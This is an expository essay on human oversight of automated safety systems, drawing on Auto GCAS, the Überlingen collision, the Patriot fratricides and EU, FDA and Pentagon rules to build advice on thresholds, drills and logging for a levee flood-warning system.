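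The record in service is more persuasive. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, reports that the system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft and can prevent 98 percent of such deaths. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports 13 pilots and 12 aircraft saved. The head of the company's Israeli division repeated that count in December 2026 while announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin sells the system and benefits from a high count, but the laboratory's count is nearly the same, and the aircraft record each recovery. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will install it too.

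In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor in Taiwan points out that the ground collision avoidance system can't act if the mission computer that sends it data has failed. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who expect the system to save them will fly more recklessly.

Little of this applies to the hospital behind the levee. Auto GCAS acts when a crash is nearly certain, and a needless pull-up usually wastes only a few seconds. The levee system's estimate of 49 percent is about as uncertain as an estimate can be, and moving the patients needlessly is expected to kill four of them.

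### Two instructions at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing were approaching each other at the same height over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich, working alone at two workstations, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

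The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction because he didn't know what the TCAS commands were. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after those commands, killing all 71 people on board.

The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the same source of instructions. Under the controller's plan, the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it, whereas under the TCAS plan the Tupolev would have passed above. Each crew followed a reasonable instruction, but the Tupolev's came from the controller and the Boeing's came from TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

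Germany's accident investigators found that the international rules for using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations body that sets those rules, later made explicit that a crew must follow TCAS even if a controller says the opposite. The rule works even if TCAS is sometimes wrong, because 36 seconds is too short to settle which source to trust, and two crews are safe only if they make the same choice.

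Conflicting orders could also arise at the levee. A regional flood system might close the river road just as the operator sends ambulances along it. Someone has to write down beforehand whose order the drivers obey.

### The Patriot losses

The Patriot shootings of 2003, in which American missile crews killed three friendly airmen, are harder to learn from because acting and waiting could both be fatal. The two aircraft were shot down under different arrangements, neither of which prevented the loss. The system classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew chose to fire. Britain's inquiry found that they had about a minute to decide. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None*, the crew that shot down a US Navy F/A-18 made the launchers ready while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired, although the crew had the power to intervene.

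Much of the danger came from the low base rate of missile attacks. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine ballistic missile attacks during the campaign. Suppose the system correctly flagged all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a threat. It would still flag about four friendly aircraft, so roughly three in ten of its alarms would be false.

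The board recommended giving operators more control over the system's major actions. More control doesn't help much if the crew spends the minute looking at the same mistaken classification. The British inquiry listed the battery's poor communications as a contributing factor, since a better link would have given the crew a wider picture of the aircraft nearby. Commanders could also have set a stricter rule in advance, such as no automatic fire along friendly aircraft's return routes unless a second kind of sensor confirmed the threat. That rule would have made a real missile on one of those routes more likely to get through, but commanders are better placed to accept that risk than a crew with a minute to decide.

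### Whose decision, and whose blame

Some people hold that a human must make every decision to kill, and that a weapon shouldn't fire if no human can decide in time. They argue that only a person can judge whether an attack is lawful and answer for it afterwards, and that nobody should die because a program put them in a category. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross took a narrower position, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict, with restrictions on the rest.

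The usual objection to requiring human approval is that a ship's crew under missile attack may die while someone deliberates. Supporters of human control can reply that automatic missile defence is acceptable because shooting down a missile kills nobody. The Patriot losses weaken that reply, because the system misidentified aircraft with people in them as missiles. A rule that allows automatic fire only at unoccupied objects therefore depends on how reliably the machine can identify them.

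Others accept automatic action wherever it measurably saves lives. They have a strong case in the F-16, where about a dozen pilots would probably have died if a human had been required to decide in the last half second. But the argument depends on measurements that are rarely available for weapons. If a missile system classified 1,000 friendly flights without a mistake in testing, its error rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. At that rate, it would misclassify 123 of the 41,000 flights.

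Critics of nominal control also object that the human's main function may be to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone", because the person nearest to a complicated system absorbs the responsibility when it fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, quotes her and argues that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having none.

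*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested how responsible people feel when a machine narrows their choices. In the experiment, 274 people watched ten videos of a simulated delivery drone running into trouble. Each time, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all. Some could choose from six actions, while for others an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

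People with only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than the others. They also made the best decisions, because until the last video the AI always left a correct action available, so a single remaining button had to be the right one. The experiment doesn't show how people would do with an AI that sometimes removes the right answer. Having two options instead of six didn't reduce people's sense of responsibility or make them more accurate.

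The paper is less clear about how responsible people thought the AI was. According to the abstract, their views on this didn't differ between the groups, but the results include a difference between people with one action and those with six. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as they leave a meaningful choice. They warn against pseudo-choices, such as a "reject all" button that can't save the drone. People with one action used that button in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

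How responsible people feel can differ from how responsible they are. Someone who had seven seconds and one usable button had little control over the outcome, so it would be unfair to blame them for it, even if they felt guilty. But the feeling is useful, because people who feel accountable are less likely to follow bad advice. That is a reason to give operators a real choice if there is time for one, and otherwise to stop pretending they have one.

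The people who set up the arrangement can also be blamed. A man who lost his wife and two children in the Überlingen collision later killed the controller. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four managers at the controller's company of negligent homicide over the conditions that had left him working alone. At the levee, the card should name the people who chose the thresholds and the staffing. If the system orders an evacuation within those limits and the levee holds, they should explain the evacuation to the town.

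### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of "high-risk" systems. These include AI that evaluates emergency calls, sets priorities for sending police, firefighters or ambulances, or triages emergency patients. The cardiac-arrest program in Copenhagen would probably count. A levee monitor might not, unless it also dispatches emergency crews, because the Act's list of critical infrastructure includes water supply but not flood defences. The Act doesn't cover purely military systems.

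Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. The article doesn't require a person to approve every output, and it sets no minimum time for a veto. Oversight measures must suit the risk and the system's autonomy, so limits set beforehand might be enough for a machine that acts in half a second. Faas and colleagues argue that pseudo-choices shouldn't satisfy the Act.

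Those duties aren't yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and makes developers state in the instructions for use what the accuracy is and how they measured it. It doesn't mention calibration, so a developer could report an excellent concordance statistic and a dispatcher would still not know whether events given a 49 percent probability happen about 49 percent of the time.

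Under American law, software that advises doctors is in some cases exempt from regulation as a medical device, provided the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance denied that exemption to software for time-critical decisions, such as sepsis alerts, because the doctor may not have time for the review. The guidance that replaced it in January 2026 is more lenient towards some software, including programs that give a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but the agency still oversees software for time-critical decisions.

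This reasoning also holds for a levee. If the operator can't examine the basis for an estimate during the emergency, someone else should examine it before the authority installs the system. However, the guidance sets no standard of calibration, so what a developer has to prove about a device's probabilities depends on the review of that device.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rewritten in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This doesn't require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against attacks that come very fast or in large numbers, the kind of work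 the Patriot does. It calls for realistic testing and for keeping unintended attacks to a minimum, but sets no acceptable error rate and no standard for how accurate an estimated probability that a target is hostile must be.

### Agreeing on thresholds in advance

The levee authority should meet with the hospital and the town before a flood threatens and agree on the expected deaths, the thresholds that follow from them, and who gives the order if the duty operator doesn't answer.

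A written threshold should also come with a rule for when to turn back. If the estimate goes from 49 to 51 percent and back to 48 within an hour, an operator who follows only the threshold will start moving patients and then recall them. Suppose half of the 4 deaths expected from a move come from getting the patients into the ambulances. Once they are aboard, finishing the move causes 2 expected deaths, and it still prevents 8 if the levee breaches. The threshold for continuing is therefore 2/8, or 25 percent, and it is lower if bringing the patients back is also dangerous. The rule on the card should be to start at 50 percent and turn back only if the estimate falls below 25.

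### Drills with wrong estimates

Operators need practice in catching bad figures, so some drills should contain a planted error, such as a gauge that stopped reporting three hours ago or a forecast for the wrong date. Most drills should have no planted error, because operators would learn to reject every estimate if all the ones in training were wrong.

The errors should also include some that change a decision and some that do not. An error that turns 30 percent into 49 changes neither decision, but one that turns 30 into 55 would cause a needless night-time evacuation of the hospital, so finding it is worth several minutes. An operator scores well in a drill by making the right decision in time, which does not require finding every error.

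It takes many drills to measure how reliably one operator catches errors. An operator who catches 16 of 20 planted errors might have a true catch rate anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. With eight operators doing 20 drills each, the authority could estimate their average rate to within about 6 percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the training works.

The planted errors must stay off the live system. In November 1979, a training scenario reached NORAD's live displays and looked like a massive Soviet attack.

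### Running the levee by hand

A backup that nobody has practised may not work. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a warning from an American safety committee that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain, the kind of accident that Auto GCAS prevents. Auto GCAS may not weaken pilots' skills in the same way, because it takes over for only a few seconds in an emergency, while an autopilot does the routine flying that keeps pilots in practice. A levee system that runs every night is more like the autopilot.

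The authority should therefore occasionally switch the system off for a drill and time how long a patrol takes to reach the embankment and read the painted marker. If the plan assumes 15 minutes and the drill takes 40, operators have to give up on a faulty system sooner than planned. The drill should take place at night and in the rain, with whoever is on duty.

Operators also need to know when to switch between human and AI control. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) modelled this choice for AI agents, with one penalty for human supervision and another for each handover. In records of agents working on software and other tasks, earlier errors helped to predict later ones. In simulations, a policy that took control back after a run of errors did better than leaving either the human or the AI in charge throughout. None of this involved an emergency, but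 it supports a rule that after one confirmed fault, operators should need less evidence to distrust the next reading. The handover penalty is a reason not to switch back at the first good reading. The authority could require the system's figures to agree with the patrol's for an hour before anyone relies on the system again.

### Keeping a log that can settle arguments

The authority can use a log to measure calibration later if it decides before the first flood what to record. Each entry should hold the exact probability before rounding, the event and time window, the software version, the age of every input, and what people did about the estimate. The log has to include low estimates on quiet nights, because a record of alarms alone would leave out breaches that the system rated at 1 percent.

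The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. Levee breaches may be decades apart, so six months is far too short. A levee authority should keep its log for as long as the levee stands.

Operators should also log their own estimate before looking at the screen, and every order they cancel, so that the authority can find out whether the veto helps. Suppose the log covers 200 orders from floods and drills, and engineers later judge that 20 of them rested on faulty evidence. The engineers must base this on the evidence itself, such as a dead gauge, and not on whether the levee held. If operators cancelled 30 orders and 15 of those were faulty, they were catching real errors. If only 3 of the 30 were faulty, that is the same 10 percent rate as among all 200 orders, so the operators did no better than cancelling at random.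 The authority should then give them a longer window or better information, or abolish the veto and work on the rule instead.
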